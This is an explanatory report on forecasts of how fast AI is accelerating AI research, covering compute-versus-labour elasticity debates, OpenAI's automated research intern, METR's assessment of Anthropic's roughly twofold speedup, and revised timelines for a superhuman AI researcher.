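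One variant of their model, described in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), separates predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale from judging whether the measured gain has any real value. A developer can test the prediction by running the larger experiment, but has no such ready test for real value. If AI improves equally fast at both, the variant puts top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in June 2027. If judgment of real value improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but it adds 20 months without any shortage of chips.

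### Whether labour can replace computing power

The research group Epoch AI, which Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, previously helped to run, made the best-known case that chips will limit AI progress. Nobody can work out from first principles which training method is best, so researchers must run experiments, and experiments take computing power. Suppose a company can run 100 sizeable experiments a month. A million AI researchers could choose those experiments better and write flawless code for them, but the company could still run only 100 a month. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow again.

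*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. If the number of chips is fixed, any chip used to run another AI researcher is unavailable for experiments.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power and companies respond by using 2% more labour per unit of computing power, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. When it is 1, output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, which with equal shares is the square root of labour times computing power. When it is 0.5, again with equal shares, output is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power). Starting from one unit of each input, thirty times the labour with the same computing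 power gives 60/31, or about 1.9 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

| Elasticity | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| About 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 4.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.5 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI used the example of American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. It concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds with estimates from across the economy that correspond to ceilings between 2 and about 100.

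Most of these values would rule out the later stages of AI 2027. Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration from a millionfold increase in effort requires an elasticity of about 0.77. AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher requires at least 0.82, and its multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence requires at least 0.92. These thresholds assume that labour and computing power have equal shares. If computing power is already the tighter constraint, its share is larger and the maximum speedup at each elasticity is lower.

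Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs can easily replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58 with this approach. With equal shares, thirty times the labour would produce about 12 times the output, and output would have no ceiling as labour grew.

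Their other specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to computing power, which suggests that staff could not replace the experiments. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, thirty times the labour would produce no extra progress.

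Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. The assumed ratio weakens the estimate near zero the most. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every company and year, so once the calculation controls for training computing power, only headcount can vary with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". But they also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, yet the result changed completely.

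Davidson had already objected to the idea that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. He argues that the number of such experiments the world could run fell considerably over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that smaller experiments can produce much of the progress. It is weaker evidence about how progress would go with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power was growing throughout.

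Like Aschenbrenner, he also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so labour is no longer the only input that grows. This reply fails if experiments have to grow in scale with the best models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve the largest training runs and the experiments in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

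Davidson also questions the use of figures from manufacturing studies. These studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They cover a year or so, and elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods because companies adapt how they work to a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one.

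These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they do not show which number would be better. Davidson's range, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, is based mostly on his sense that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He formed this view by discussing with AI researchers what abundant labour could do, such as run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

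Forethought concludes that computing power is unlikely to stop an explosion early but may well do so after a few orders of magnitude. Within Davidson's range, the choice of value makes little difference with thirty times the labour, but with a thousand times the labour, the pace is already either 10 or 32 times today's. He sees a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware. He is unsure whether he disagrees with Epoch AI's conclusion.

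Erdil's current probabilities are not far from Davidson's. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, 2026, records a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil described a software-only singularity as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too thin for high confidence and gave such a singularity a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

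Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. The Dwarkesh Podcast had interviewed him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu earlier, in 2025, and titled the opening discussion with the claim that AGI would take another three decades. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

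## What AI laboratories and outside evaluators reported in 2026

Forecasters outside the AI companies have had to guess how much AI already speeds up the companies' research. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published some of its own figures, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had the intern-level assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

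Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. This ratio measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a failed attempt counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

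OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding troubleshooting sessions. Agents therefore now do more than write code, but people still choose what to work on.

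Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so an intern may need a good deal of help with a task lasting several days.

AI 2027's superhuman coder is a far higher bar. Its 30 agents per engineer, each working at 30 times the best engineer's speed, would supply 900 days of top-level coding per engineer per day. The figure of 3.1 isn't directly comparable, because it records how much researchers chose to run rather than the most they could have run, and it doesn't measure the quality of the work. But a system that often needs help with half a day's work is far from finishing six weeks of work in a day, as each of those agents would. The intern's definition is broader in that it also covers research tasks other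 than coding.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined the target, took the measurements and graded the result. The company expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than its usage figures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly.

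One episode suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August, OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Greater use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, evidently because researchers had other work waiting for the chips.

At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

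### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, and kept the right to refuse requests and redact non-public information.

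METR bases its public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

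Any such estimate depends on where the analyst divides the old trend from the new one. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's figures from April 2026, which illustrate this. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4, because the new trend then consisted of little more than the jump to Mythos Preview two months later. METR had another half-year of data, but its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

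When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Until that is settled, it is risky to treat Anthropic's doubling as typical of the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A sustained acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's internal models are included, and outsiders cannot test those.

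METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on this point, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

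Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The benchmarks are a further weakness. They consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum, which makes further improvement hard to see. METR's evaluators have the same difficulty with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

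### Anthropic's threshold

Whether progress has slightly less or slightly more than doubled in speed has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

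In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

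By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of two, so measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic has met it.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

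Cotra argues from a three-step calculation that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

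Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and follow the Cobb-Douglas formula, output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in computing power used to make up for this, but they continue at roughly their old rates, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift from AI has to be about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth more than having ten times the staff.

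The squaring in the middle step makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different accelerations, assuming that AI causes all of the acceleration in each case.

| Acceleration of progress | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied half of earlier growth | Labour uplift if they supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
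| 1.4 times (all developers) | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

METR's range for the acceleration therefore runs from a modest uplift to one larger than Cotra's, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The calculation also bears on the dispute over computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal shares, adding labour can at most double research output. This is the tightest ceiling proposed, and it is probably wrong if METR's central estimate is right and AI is the cause, because doubling the pace of progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The ceiling does allow an acceleration of 1.4, which requires algorithms to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

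### Why self-reported uplift is weak evidence

Cotra supports the tenfold figure with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. METR gave these reports little weight because they came from Slack polls that people answered without much thought.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, criticised the staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that its model was not close to automating research, so a poor survey can understate AI's progress as well as overstate it. Staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking,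 four times as fast.

Such impressions can be far from accurate. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do each task with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the developers overestimated its benefit by 40 percentage points on average.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest a speedup but do not establish one. With AI, developers from the first experiment took 18% less time on tasks (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

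These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long a task had taken. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so researchers must depend more on surveys.

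METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but this would add little value if the project hardly needed one.

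Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The respondents were not a representative sample, and few of the people METR emailed replied.

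The answers depend heavily on the question asked, and a quick poll is a poor check on Cotra's calculation. Anthropic's figure of 12 could still be right, since its staff use stronger models than most of METR's respondents had.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

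Their shared expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a clear change even for Kokotajlo, who had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, but they also tried several methods of estimating the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
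|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
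| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's index or METR's reading of it, and another depends on the staff's reports of their own productivity, which the forecasters concede may be too high.

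The earliest date comes from selecting the rare runs in which the group's model produced a speedup of 1.7. Selecting those runs is reasonable if METR's estimate is accurate. But a speedup of 1.3 would not surprise METR, so someone who had trusted the model in August might conclude that the true speedup is below 1.7. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of those selected for the 1.7 speedup alone.

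Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to explain why their earlier model had failed to predict the acceleration, but reached no firm answer.

Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.
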